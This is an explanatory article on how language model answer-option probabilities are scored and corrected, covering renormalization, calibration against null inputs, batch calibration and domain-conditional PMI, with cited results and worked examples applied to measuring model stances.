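# Correcting language model answer-option probabilities: calibration, length normalization and option-order averaging

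## How answer options are scored and what distorts the scores

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To find out which answer a model favors on a question, such as whether a lie can be justified, researchers often compare the probabilities it assigns to a few answers fixed in advance. This gives them numbers instead of a written response. It also works on a base model, which has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that these scores can rank models too weak to write a usable answer.

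An answer's probability also depends on its length, how common its wording is, and its letter or position in the list, none of which has anything to do with the question.

### From tokens to a log-likelihood

Models work in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. After any prompt, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. Most answers run over several tokens, so their probability has to come from the chain rule: take the probability of the first token given the prompt, multiply it by the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and carry on to the end. Long products of small numbers are awkward, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a prompt x and an answer y of m tokens, the sum is the answer's log-likelihood:

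log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Suppose a model is scoring the answer "Yes, mostly" to the question "Should cities close their centres to private cars?" It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, then the comma 0.40, then "mostly" 0.05. The product is 0.006, a log-likelihood (in natural logarithms) of about −5.1. The rival answer, "No", is a single token with probability 0.20, a log-likelihood of about −1.6. In this invented example, "No" is 33 times as probable as "Yes, mostly", even though the model is more likely to begin with "Yes". The shorter answer also benefits because its score covers every reply that starts with "No", including "No, except on Sundays", while the longer answer's score covers only replies that start with its three exact tokens.

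Scoring an answer takes little computation. As Biderman and colleagues describe it, the evaluator appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model once over the joined text, and reads off the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. The main practical obstacle is that many commercial interfaces expose few or none of these probabilities.

### Cloze form and lettered form

There are two common ways to put the car question to a model.

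| Form | Text in the prompt | What the researcher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Question: Should cities close their centres to private cars? Answer: | "Yes, mostly" and "No" |
| Lettered | Question: Should cities close their centres to private cars? A: Yes, mostly. B: No. Answer: | "A" and "B" |

In cloze form, the researcher scores each answer's full text as a continuation of the question, and the prompt does not show the other options. The score measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording after the question. In lettered form, the prompt lists the options with labels, and the researcher scores only the labels. The model must then also match an answer to its letter, which is a separate skill. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) adds a hybrid, in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the researcher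 scores their full text.

The difference is large even when a question has a right answer. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured Mistral-7B at 50.1% correct in cloze form and 72.4% in lettered form. Falcon-7B instead fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options would give, probably because it could not handle the letters. Qian and colleagues found that cloze form gave the more informative signal for their small models, and that lettered form became competitive for larger ones.

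Stance studies use both the cloze form and the lettered form. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses the cloze form, scoring fixed candidate replies to value-laden scenarios as continuations without showing them in the prompt. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses the lettered form with digits instead of letters, reading the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" on an agreement scale. The two forms measure different things, so a model's lean in one may not agree with its lean in the other.

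### Renormalization and the stance score

A model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, and the listed answers may receive very little of it. Suppose that after an opinion question, "Agree" gets 3% and "Disagree" gets 1%. The other 96% goes to "It depends", "Well", a line break and thousands of other openings. Most studies renormalize by dividing each option's probability by the sum for all the options, which makes the options add up to one and ignores all other continuations. Here 0.03 divided by 0.04 is 0.75, so a study would report "75% agree". A model with 72% on "Agree" and 24% on "Disagree" would get the same figure.

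That figure is a stance score, the number a study reports as the model's leaning. The score can be a share, as here, or log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities. In this example the log-odds are log(0.03/0.01), or about 1.1. Zero means no preference, and a negative value means a lean towards "Disagree". With two options, each measure can be converted into the other, but log-odds do not flatten out near the extremes. A move from 98% to 99% adds only one percentage point to the share but 0.7 to the log-odds, about as much as a move from 50% to 67%. Renormalizing leaves log-odds unchanged because the common divisor cancels, so log-odds don't show the 96% of probability that fell outside the two options.

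Qian and colleagues use separate metrics for the answer's raw probability and its probability given that the reply is among the options. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) call the options' summed probability the probability mass on answer choices. Renormalization discards this total, which they measured for six models of the GPT-3 generation. On MMLU, a large exam-style test, the answer options held about 0% of the probability when the prompt showed neither the question nor the options. Listing the options without the question raised the total to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only about three more points, though it raised accuracy by about twelve. So a high total mostly shows that the model has picked up the format. In lettered form with one worked example in the prompt,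 the total came close to 100% for all six models. The 4% case is therefore mainly a problem with cloze prompts, or with lettered prompts that fail to establish the format.

How a study handles missing answer options can matter as much as how it normalizes the scores. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the 20 most likely first tokens, keeps those that are option letters, gives each missing letter a capped share of the leftover probability, and renormalizes. If no usable letter appears, it records a uniform distribution, so a model that didn't use the answer format is counted as perfectly undecided.

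Renormalized scores do not show how the model would answer if it had to choose from the shorter list, because changing the list changes the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested a similar idea on lists with several correct choices by deleting the correct choice with the highest probability and sending the list again. For a model called Jev, on questions from the HotpotQA set, renormalizing the old probabilities predicted an average of 0.80 for the next correct choice, but the shortened list gave 0.67. For GPT-6 Luna Decisions on another set, the prediction was too low, at 0.40 compared with 0.49 observed.

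### Four distortions

Option length, wording, labels and position can all distort the scores, and each has prompted its own correction. Length and wording mostly affect the cloze form, because the single letters scored in the lettered form are equally short and carry no content. Labels and position affect the lettered form.

Answer length is the simplest source of distortion. Every additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so a summed log-likelihood can never rise as an answer grows. If each token has a probability of one half, a two-token answer scores 0.25 and a six-token answer about 0.016. Survey options often differ in length for good reasons. "Only when a life is at risk" needs more words than "Never", and the extra words lower the score of the more qualified position.

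Common wording raises a phrase's score after almost any question. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observed that generic replies such as "I don't know" often get high probability. They also reported that GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gave "Canada" the higher probability when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA". The size of the effect varies by model. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) tried the same example on GPT-2 and RedPajama, with both options listed in the prompt, and found that both models ranked "U.S. of A." above "Canada".

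Surface-form competition is the splitting of one idea's probability among its different wordings. Holtzman and colleagues illustrate it with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible listed option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model is far more likely to produce "Bathtub", which leaves less probability for "Whirlpool bath". The option can then score lower than "Puddle", which has fewer alternative wordings. The rarity of "Whirlpool bath" makes the problem worse, but splitting also happens between common wordings. If one opinion had ten equally common phrasings, each would get a tenth of its probability.

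Wiegreffe and colleagues showed that the probability an option loses to its synonyms cannot exceed the total probability outside the listed options. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, synonyms cannot change which one wins. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 outside. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "whirlpool bath" would still lead by 0.55 to 0.45.

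A stance score needs a stricter test than a quiz because the size of the score matters as well as which option wins. The renormalized share for the word "bath" is 61%, but the share for the idea of a bath, however it is worded, could be from 55% to 65%, depending on which option's synonyms hold the missing tenth of the probability. The same arithmetic gives a range of 3% to 99% for the earlier opinion question, where the published figure was "75% agree".

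Models can still prefer certain labels or positions when the options are letters. A model may favour the token "A" whatever it stands for, or whichever option comes first or last. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models rate interviews for symptoms, with letters standing for answers from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Reversing which letter stood for which answer, while keeping the interviews and symptom descriptions the same, changed the share of people the models flagged as likely depressed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85.

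### Options that share a first token

To save effort, many researchers score each answer using only the probability of its first token. This fails when two answers start with the same token, as often happens on agreement scales. "Strongly agree" and "Strongly disagree" both begin with "Strongly", which indicates the strength of the opinion but not its direction.

"Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" begin with the same token, so the first token's probability can't distinguish them. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, had this problem with a seven-point scale on two instruction-trained models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. They multiplied the probability of "Strongly" by the probability of "Agree" or "Disagree" at the next position, then renormalized over all seven options. For example, if "Strongly" has probability 0.60, and the next token is "Disagree" with probability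 0.9 and "Agree" with probability 0.1, then "Strongly Disagree" gets 0.54 and "Strongly Agree" gets 0.06 before renormalization.

This repair uses the chain rule again and is the right one, but it may not have gone far enough. The scale also contained "Somewhat Agree" and "Somewhat Disagree", which also begin with the same word, yet the paper describes the five remaining options as sharing no first token. If the shared token's full probability was counted for both options, a firm answer for either would look like an even split between them. Qi and Lerman report that their measure of spread, which runs from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (all seven equal), had a floor of about 0.35, which they attribute to leftover probability on the other labels. An even split between two of the seven options gives 0.36, which is consistent with such an error but could be a coincidence.

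Digits, such as those in the "1" to "5" scale on human rights, avoid the problem. A smaller problem can occur in any format. Software usually tokenizes the prompt and the answer separately, which may split the text differently from how the model mostly saw it split in training. A trailing space in the prompt is enough to cause this, so Biderman and colleagues move trailing spaces into the answer.

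### Two senses of "calibration"

Papers in this area use "calibration" in two senses. Here it means measuring what an instrument reads with no input and subtracting that from its readings. Lin compares a model rater to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero. In that study, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people by depression soundly and almost equally well, but their zero points were off, so in their typical set-ups Qwen would flag 24 people in 100 and Mistral 80.

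In the other sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, adapt this idea to numerical ratings by counting a rating as right if it falls within a set tolerance of a human annotator's score. To measure the error, they sort the ratings into bands by confidence, take the gap in each band between average confidence and the proportion right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more ratings. GPT-5-mini had an average gap of 0.47 on their tasks, even though it tracked the human ratings more closely than any other model they tried.

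Calibrating confidence requires an answer key. Zeroing seems not to, which is much of its appeal for stance questions, but someone still has to show that the new zero is right. On a quiz, the check is accuracy. This check is imperfect because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note, accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the distortion that the correction was meant to remove. Lin could check the models' depression ratings against questionnaires that the patients had filled in. Resetting each rater's threshold with 40 such cases raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut disagreement between raters from 40% of decisions to 20%.

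We have no record of a model's true opinion on closing city centres to cars, so if a correction moves its score from 75% "agree" to 55%, we have no correct answer to show whether it removed a bias or part of the opinion. One check is to compare the score with what the model writes, though the two often disagree. Another is consistency, which Lin tested in models rating patients' symptoms. Across raters, the consistency among a rater's eight symptom scores had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.02), while agreement across rewordings of the instructions had a correlation of 0.71. But when Lin used that agreement to choose a set-up for each model, the choices were no better than a sensible default, and Lin needed the patients' own questionnaires to discover this.

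## Calibrating against an empty input: GPT-3 and "N/A"

Calibrating a language model against an empty input goes back to Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*. They wanted to explain why GPT-3, OpenAI's large base model of 2020, did well with one prompt and badly with another that differed only in trivial ways. They used few-shot prompts, which put a few solved examples before the new case. In one task, the smallest GPT-3 they tried classified film reviews as positive or negative after four examples. Reordering the examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%.

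Zhao and colleagues traced these swings to three biases. Majority label bias makes the model favour the most frequent answer among the examples. Recency bias makes it favour answers near the end of the prompt, and can outweigh majority label bias. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Common token bias makes the model favour words that were frequent in the pretraining text. On DBPedia, a set of short encyclopedia entries spread evenly over 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a topic more often when the topic's name was more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

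Common token bias can affect any study that scores answer words. The other two biases arise only when the prompt contains solved examples. Researchers studying opinions might prefer to leave these out, but Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a solved example helps keep the probability on the listed options. Anyone questioning a base model therefore has a reason to include one, and the answer it shows will bias the model's next answer.

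### Setting the zero

Together, the three biases usually just shift the model's probabilities, which still separate good reviews from bad ones, but at a cutoff other than 50%. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 could reach 94% accuracy if a review counted as positive only when the probability of "positive" was above 68%. Finding that cutoff required labeled reviews, and Zhao and colleagues wanted a method that needed none.

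Their solution was to run the prompt with nothing in it. One of their prompts labels "Subpar acting." as Negative and "Beautiful film." as Positive, then leaves a slot for a new review. With "N/A" in the slot, GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8% and Negative 38.2%. An unbiased model, they reasoned, would split evenly, so the extra 11.8 points must come from the prompt and the label words. The correction, contextual calibration, is:

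q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p holds the options' renormalized probabilities for a real review, and p_cf holds their probabilities for the null input ("cf" stands for content-free). Multiplying by the matrix W divides the Positive probability by 0.618 and the Negative probability by 0.382, and the larger quotient determines the label. Because the two probabilities add up to one, the label is Positive exactly when the Positive probability is above 61.8%, so a review at 60% Positive now counts as Negative.

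In log-odds, the division subtracts a constant. The log-odds of Positive for "N/A" are log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, so calibration subtracts 0.48 from the log-odds of every review scored with this prompt. Domain-conditional PMI makes a closely related subtraction. With two options and one prompt, contextual calibration moves the cutoff for predicting Positive but doesn't change how the reviews rank against each other.

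Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting p_cf from p instead of dividing by it. With two renormalized options, this gives the same 61.8% cutoff, but with three or more options, the two methods can lead to different answers. Division worked better for classification and subtraction for generating text.

The baseline measured with "N/A" applies only to the prompt used to measure it. Changing the examples or their order changes the probabilities the model gives each label when the input is "N/A". A researcher who rewords a questionnaire's instructions therefore has to measure the baseline again. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on this by treating each added example as an update to the model's prior probabilities for the labels.

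### The results of 2021

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 at 2.7, 13 and 175 billion. The models did six kinds of text classification, recalled facts and extracted details from sentences. Prompts contained zero, one, four or eight examples, and the researchers drew five random sets of examples for each task. To calibrate, they averaged the model's probabilities over three null inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder. These are some of the classification results, in percent correct.

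| Model | Task | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | AGNews (four news topics) | 0 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| GPT-3 175B | DBPedia (14 topics) | 0 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
| GPT-3 175B | RTE (does one text imply another?) | 0 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| GPT-3 175B | SST-2 (film reviews) | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| GPT-2 | SST-2 | 0 | 60.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-2 | CB (true, false or neither) | 0 | 44.6 | 17.9 |

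Most results improved, some by a lot. On AGNews, the correction came close to the best result any division of this kind could give, which the team calculated from labelled data. There was little to gain where GPT-3 already did well. The correction failed badly in the last row, where 17.9% is well below the third that guessing among three labels would give. These figures describe base models from 2019 and 2020, and newer models respond differently.

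Accuracy also depended on the choice of null input. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction. It rose to 69.1% with "the" as the null input, 74.2% with "N/A", 79.3% with a string of random letters and 79.4% with "the man." On AGNews, however, "the man." did worse than "N/A". Every null input tested improved accuracy on both tasks, which supports Zhao and colleagues' statement that "many good choices exist". They picked their three-way average because it scored best on AGNews.

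A stance study has no accuracy score to help it choose a null input, and it also has to decide how much of the item to delete. For a test of factual recall, Zhao and colleagues replaced only the subject, giving "N/A was born in". The car question could become "N/A" or "Should cities N/A?", but the second keeps any lean that comes from the words "Should cities". If several reasonable null inputs give different zero points, the stance score is uncertain by at least the spread between them, and a study can report that range.

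### Same choice, different strength

The softmax in the formula did not affect any of these accuracies. Zhao and colleagues predicted the answer with the largest entry of Wp, and softmax keeps the entries in the same order because it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The softmax does matter a great deal when measuring the strength of a stance.

Suppose GPT-3 scores a review at 99% Positive and 1% Negative, and scores "N/A" at 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.99/0.618 = 1.602 and 0.01/0.382 = 0.026. Renormalizing these two values gives 98% Positive, while applying a softmax to them gives 83%. Both methods choose Positive, but a reader would take 98% to mean near-certainty and 83% to mean Positive with some doubt.

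Followed literally, the formula can never give more than 83% Positive or less than 7% with this prompt, however certain the model is. Even if the null input came out at exactly 50/50, leaving nothing to correct, the softmax would turn complete certainty into 88%. This happens because the formula applies the softmax to quotients of probabilities, while a softmax normally takes logits, the model's raw scores on a logarithmic scale. Zhao and colleagues note that corrections like theirs usually apply to logits, but OpenAI's interface gave them only probabilities. For a stance score, renormalizing the quotients makes more sense than applying the softmax, because only renormalizing subtracts a constant from the log-odds. If a study reports only that it "applied contextual calibration", readers can't tell which version it used or how strong its stances are.

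Accuracy on a two-way quiz only tests which side of the cutoff an item falls on, so even the renormalized strength has not really been checked. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, criticize the whole family of bias corrections on these grounds, saying they target accuracy and not trustworthy probabilities. Their own method adjusts the strength by rescaling the model's confidence on a new case, based on how confident it was on the solved examples in the prompt and whether it got them right. It can't be used for opinion items because they have no right answers.

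### When "N/A" has content

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) object in *Batch Calibration* that "N/A" is not an empty input in tasks that compare two texts. QNLI, for instance, pairs a question with a sentence, and the model judges whether the sentence answers the question. With "N/A" in both slots, the two texts are identical, and the model leans towards "entailment", the label for a match. That is a reasonable judgement, but contextual calibration treats it as bias and corrects for it on every real pair. With contextual calibration, the QNLI accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of Google's 2023 model PaLM 2, fell from 81.2% to 56.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy of the larger PaLM 2-L rose from 64.7% to 69.7%, so the effect is hard to predict.

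Calibrating against a single text can also introduce bias. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that calibrating GPT-J, an open base model with six billion parameters, against "N/A" biased its classification of reviews towards positive. Repeating "N/A" several times made the bias worse, but using the same number of random English words did not cause it.

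Fei and colleagues also found a bias that testing with "N/A" or random English words cannot reveal. They gave GPT-J random words from a dataset of tweets for hate-speech detection and asked it to choose between "neutral" and "hate". It gave "hate" a probability of 95%, but favored neither option when given random English words. The tweets' vocabulary alone was enough to make the model favor "hate", although nearly half of the real tweets were neutral.

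Their remedy, domain-context calibration, uses such scrambled text as the null input. The researcher pools the words of all the unlabelled test items, draws as many at random as an average item contains, and records the options' probabilities. The researcher repeats this 20 times, averages each option's probability, and divides the option's probability on the real input by that average. On three sets of tweets, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, was 56.0 uncorrected, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 with domain-context calibration. Using scrambled words doesn't solve the problem on two-text tasks, however. On QNLI, Zhou and colleagues got 65.6% this way with PaLM 2-S, compared with 81.2% uncorrected.

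Domain-context calibration with scrambled words from the items raises a problem for opinions that it doesn't raise for hate speech detection. A tweet with ugly vocabulary can be harmless, so it is a mistake to classify tweets by vocabulary alone. But suppose a questionnaire is all about traffic, and a model leans towards "agree" whenever "cars", "pollution" and "children" appear together. That lean may be a shallow association, or it may be most of whatever attitude the model has to traffic. The calibration removes it in both cases.

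### Using the real questions as the zero

Zhou and colleagues drop the null input. Their method, Batch Calibration, averages each option's log-probability over a batch of real inputs and subtracts that average from the option's score on each input. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for strong results. On QNLI, PaLM 2-S reached 82.5%. Over 13 tasks, Batch Calibration raised the model's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. Batch Calibration sometimes reduced accuracy, as in a run without examples on CB, which has only 56 test items, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 67.9%.

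*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) lists the need for a batch of test inputs as a drawback of several calibration methods. The items in a questionnaire can easily serve as the batch, but Batch Calibration treats the average lean across the batch as bias. That is reasonable for a set of reviews split evenly between good and bad. Questionnaire answers may not be balanced, though, and their average lean may be what the researcher wants to measure.

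Suppose, with invented figures, that a model really favours restricting cars and agrees with four proposals to do so. If its average log-odds of agreeing are 1.73, Batch Calibration subtracts 1.73 from the log-odds for each proposal.

| Proposal | "Agree" before | "Agree" after |
|---|---|---|
| Close the centre to private cars | 95% | 77% |
| Charge drivers to enter | 90% | 61% |
| Remove half the parking spaces | 80% | 41% |
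| Ban petrol cars | 60% | 21% |

The model's uncorrected scores favoured agreeing with all four proposals, but its corrected scores favour rejecting two. The correction preserves the order of the items, so a researcher could still tell that the model's scores show more support for closing the centre than for banning petrol cars. But the corrected scores no longer show whether the model supported the proposals overall, because a second model that opposed all four, with the same gaps between the items, would get the same corrected scores.

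Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, state that an unbiased model's average scores for the options should be equal only if the right answers are equally divided among the options, a condition this questionnaire doesn't meet. Their own correction also subtracts averages, but takes them from about 100 questions with known answers, chosen to meet that condition.

A researcher can balance opinion items, which have no right answers, by pairing each statement with its opposite. Suppose a model gives 90% "agree" to closing the centre to cars and 30% "agree" to keeping it open to them. The average of the two log-odds is 0.67, which measures the model's general tendency to say "agree". Subtracting 0.67 from each statement's log-odds gives 82% and 18%, which are consistent with each other and still clearly favour closing. This only works if the two statements are true opposites. If the second is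 milder than the first, the average includes some of the model's opinion.

### Tests on newer models

In 2026, Bhatt and Ivanova retested both older methods on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. They measured bias separately from accuracy, as *Beyond Performance* (2024) had done for Llama-2. Their measure compares the share of questions for which the model gave each answer with the share for which that answer was correct. It ranges from 0, when the shares match, to 1.

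For the base model, contextual calibration still helped on questions with fixed answer words. It raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on four sets of yes/no questions. On two entailment sets it raised accuracy by 12 and 9 points but barely changed the bias, so those gains are poor evidence that the correction found the right baseline.

On MMLU, where the options are lettered, the same correction lowered the base model's accuracy by 10 to 14 points. In the social science part, the model's answers were spread almost evenly over the letters, with a bias of 0.04, but contextual calibration raised the bias to 0.39. In the humanities it reached 0.53, the bias that would result if 78% of the answers were one letter. Bhatt and Ivanova don't say why. If "N/A" replaced the options as well as the question, part of the reason may be that the letters in the null prompt had nothing to refer to. With Batch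 Calibration, accuracy stayed within a point of the uncorrected level on all four parts of the test.

Contextual calibration changed the instruction-trained version's accuracy much less, by between −1.7 and +4.4 points across all ten sets. Most stance studies today involve questioning models of this kind, so the large gains reported in 2021 are a poor guide to how much calibration would help them.

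Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested contextual calibration on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, using labels that form a scale, such as "very negative" to "very positive". Calibration lowered accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across five datasets. It also raised the rate at which the model changed its answer when the scale's numbering was reversed, by 3.3 points. Rating scales are common in opinion research, so this is the closest of the newer tests to a questionnaire, though its questions still have right answers. Both 2026 comparisons of the method used models with about eight billion parameters, so they don't show how it affects the largest current models.

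A researcher also can't reliably measure the bias once and reuse it. Bhatt and Ivanova took the correction terms from their own method and applied them to a different model, prompt or dataset. They counted a transfer as a success if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. About 10% of transfers between models or between prompts succeeded, as did 22% of transfers between datasets.

### Should a model be indifferent when asked nothing?

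Contextual calibration and domain-context calibration both assume that a fair model gives every option the same probability after the null input. Neither method tests this assumption, and the corrected scores depend on it. Stance questions have no correct answers, so a stance study can't justify the assumption by showing that calibration improves accuracy, and has to justify it on other grounds.

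Calibrating against "N/A" is most reasonable when the options mirror each other and nothing favours one of them in advance. "Agree" and "disagree" come close, provided half the statements are worded in each direction. If a model gives "agree" 62% after "N/A", and also agrees too readily with both a statement and its opposite, the bias is towards the word rather than an opinion, and it is safe to subtract. If the bias reverses when the statement is reversed, it reflects the model's stance, and a constant correction to "agree" should not remove it.

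The assumption is wrong for an option such as "don't know", which is a sensible answer to an empty question. Suppose a model gives "agree" 15%, "disagree" 15% and "don't know" 70% after the null input, and 30%, 10% and 60% on the real question about cars. Contextual calibration divides each figure by its null value. After renormalizing, "agree" has 57% and "don't know" 24%, so the model appears to agree even though it originally gave most of its probability to "don't know". The midpoint of an agreement scale has the same problem, because "neither agree nor disagree" is also a sensible answer to an empty question.

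Defaults that come from training are harder to judge. Suppose a model is asked whether it may do something, with "N/A" in place of the action, and it gives "No" a probability of 80%. It might simply favour the word "No". It might also be cautious about permissions it can't evaluate, and that caution would affect how it handles real requests. If it also gives "No" 80% on a real request, the corrected probability is 50%.

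That 50% correctly measures how far this particular request moved the model from where it started, but it is a bad estimate of how often the model would say "No". After the correction, log-odds of zero mean that the model's preference between the options is the same as it was for the null input, not that it has no preference. A study of what a topic adds can use the corrected score, but a study of what the model is disposed to answer also needs the uncorrected score and the null score, which is the difference between the two, so that readers can see how much of the reported stance was there before the question.

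## Dividing out an answer's prior probability: COPA and CommonsenseQA

Contextual calibration suits tasks that always use the same few labels, because one null input per prompt gives a baseline for all of them. Most multiple-choice tests offer different answers for each question. Holtzman and colleagues proposed domain-conditional PMI for such tests in 2021. It compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a few words that set up the task without the question.

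PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a question x and an answer y it is:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

P(y), the answer's prior probability, is how likely the model is to produce the answer without seeing the question. If the question makes an answer three times as probable, the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. The PMI is the same whether the answer's probability rises from 10% to 30% or from one in a million to three in a million.

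By Bayes' rule, PMI also equals log P(x | y) − log P(x). P(x) is the same for every option, so the option with the highest PMI is also the one that makes the question most probable. Scoring the question given the answer is the basis of Holtzman and colleagues' main experiment, and it also explains some odd results when the answers are opinions.

### From no context to "because"

COPA tests reasoning about everyday cause and effect. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers two endings, "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability, though bars usually close because it is late.

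Correcting this with plain PMI means dividing by the probability of "it was 3 AM" with nothing before it. Holtzman and colleagues found that such estimates "vary wildly". GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained to continue documents, not to estimate how likely a fragment is on its own, and many test answers are extremely rare on the web. The estimates are therefore small and unreliable, which makes the PMI scores unreliable too.

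Their solution was to replace the empty context with a short string typical of the task, usually the end of the prompt. For the bar, the string is "because":

PMI_DC = log P(y | "The bar closed because") − log P(y | "because")

The score now compares how likely "it was 3 AM" is as a reason for the bar closing with how likely it is as a reason for anything. With this correction, GPT-3 chose 3 AM. Each task has its own string, such as "the answer is:" for general questions and "The story continues:" for story endings.

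### Gains and losses on GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues tested the method on 16 test sets with four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3, mostly without solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage correct for the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. "Prior only" means choosing the option with the highest probability after the domain string, without showing the model the question. "Averaged" means dividing each option's log-likelihood by its number of tokens.

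| Test | Guessing | Prior only | Raw | Averaged | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| BoolQ (yes or no about a passage) | 50 | 37.8 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |

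PMI had the best score, or tied for it, on 10 of the 16 test sets. The "prior only" column largely explains where it helped. On OpenBookQA, the prior alone did far worse than guessing, so the right answer was usually worded less predictably than the wrong ones. Dividing out the prior removed a misleading signal and raised accuracy by 25 points. On HellaSwag and ARC Easy, the prior alone scored well above guessing, so dividing it out removed useful information. COPA doesn't fit this pattern, since its prior was slightly helpful and PMI still gained four points.

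Holtzman and colleagues give reasons for the failures. GPT-2 wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many are on topic but strange. A model can rule out such an ending without reading the passage, but PMI discounts that evidence. In ARC Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, such as a textbook sentence on how clouds form, and these have high priors. BoolQ was too hard for the models. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.2%, while the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 58.5% with raw scores and 53.5% with PMI.

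For the largest model, PMI also beat the published results for contextual calibration on four of the five test sets where both were available. The comparison isn't clean, because the prompts differed. On AGNews, uncorrected GPT-3 scored 43.9% with Zhao and colleagues' prompt and 75.4% with Holtzman and colleagues' prompt. The corrected scores were much closer, at 73.9% for contextual calibration and 74.7% for PMI.

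Later base models showed the same pattern of gains and losses. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compared four ways of scoring cloze answers on 15 base models of one to 70 billion parameters. PMI worked best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, for ten on the harder part of ARC and for eight on CommonsenseQA, but for none on HellaSwag or ARC Easy. The standard therefore prescribes PMI only for the first three tests. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), which compares ways of pretraining, still used PMI for the same three.

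Gu and colleagues considered using PMI on BoolQ to cancel a model's lean towards "yes" or "no", but decided against it. They argue that a model ought to be able to produce such common words without help, especially after solved examples that contain them. This is a judgement about what the test should measure, and researchers studying opinions also have to make that judgement for their own tests.

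### COPA Flipped

Better accuracy doesn't show that PMI works by removing surface-form competition. To test that explanation, Holtzman and colleagues rearranged COPA so that competition between answers could not occur. They moved the options into the prompt, swapped "because" for "so", and had the model score the same ending each time:

| Version | Prompt | Text scored |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | The bar closed because | it was crowded / it was 3 AM |
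| COPA Flipped | It was crowded so / It was 3 AM so | the bar closed |

In the original version, "it was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the second wording was about 55 times less probable, though it is just as good an answer. In the flipped version, "the bar closed" scored about −12 after either time and lower after "It was crowded so". Both times could score well as explanations because they did not compete with each other for probability.

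Raw, averaged and PMI scores all reached 83.6% on COPA Flipped with the largest GPT-3. The same string is scored after every option, so dividing by its length or subtracting its prior changes all the options' scores in the same way and can't change which one wins. The three methods would therefore agree for any model, whether or not competition affected it.

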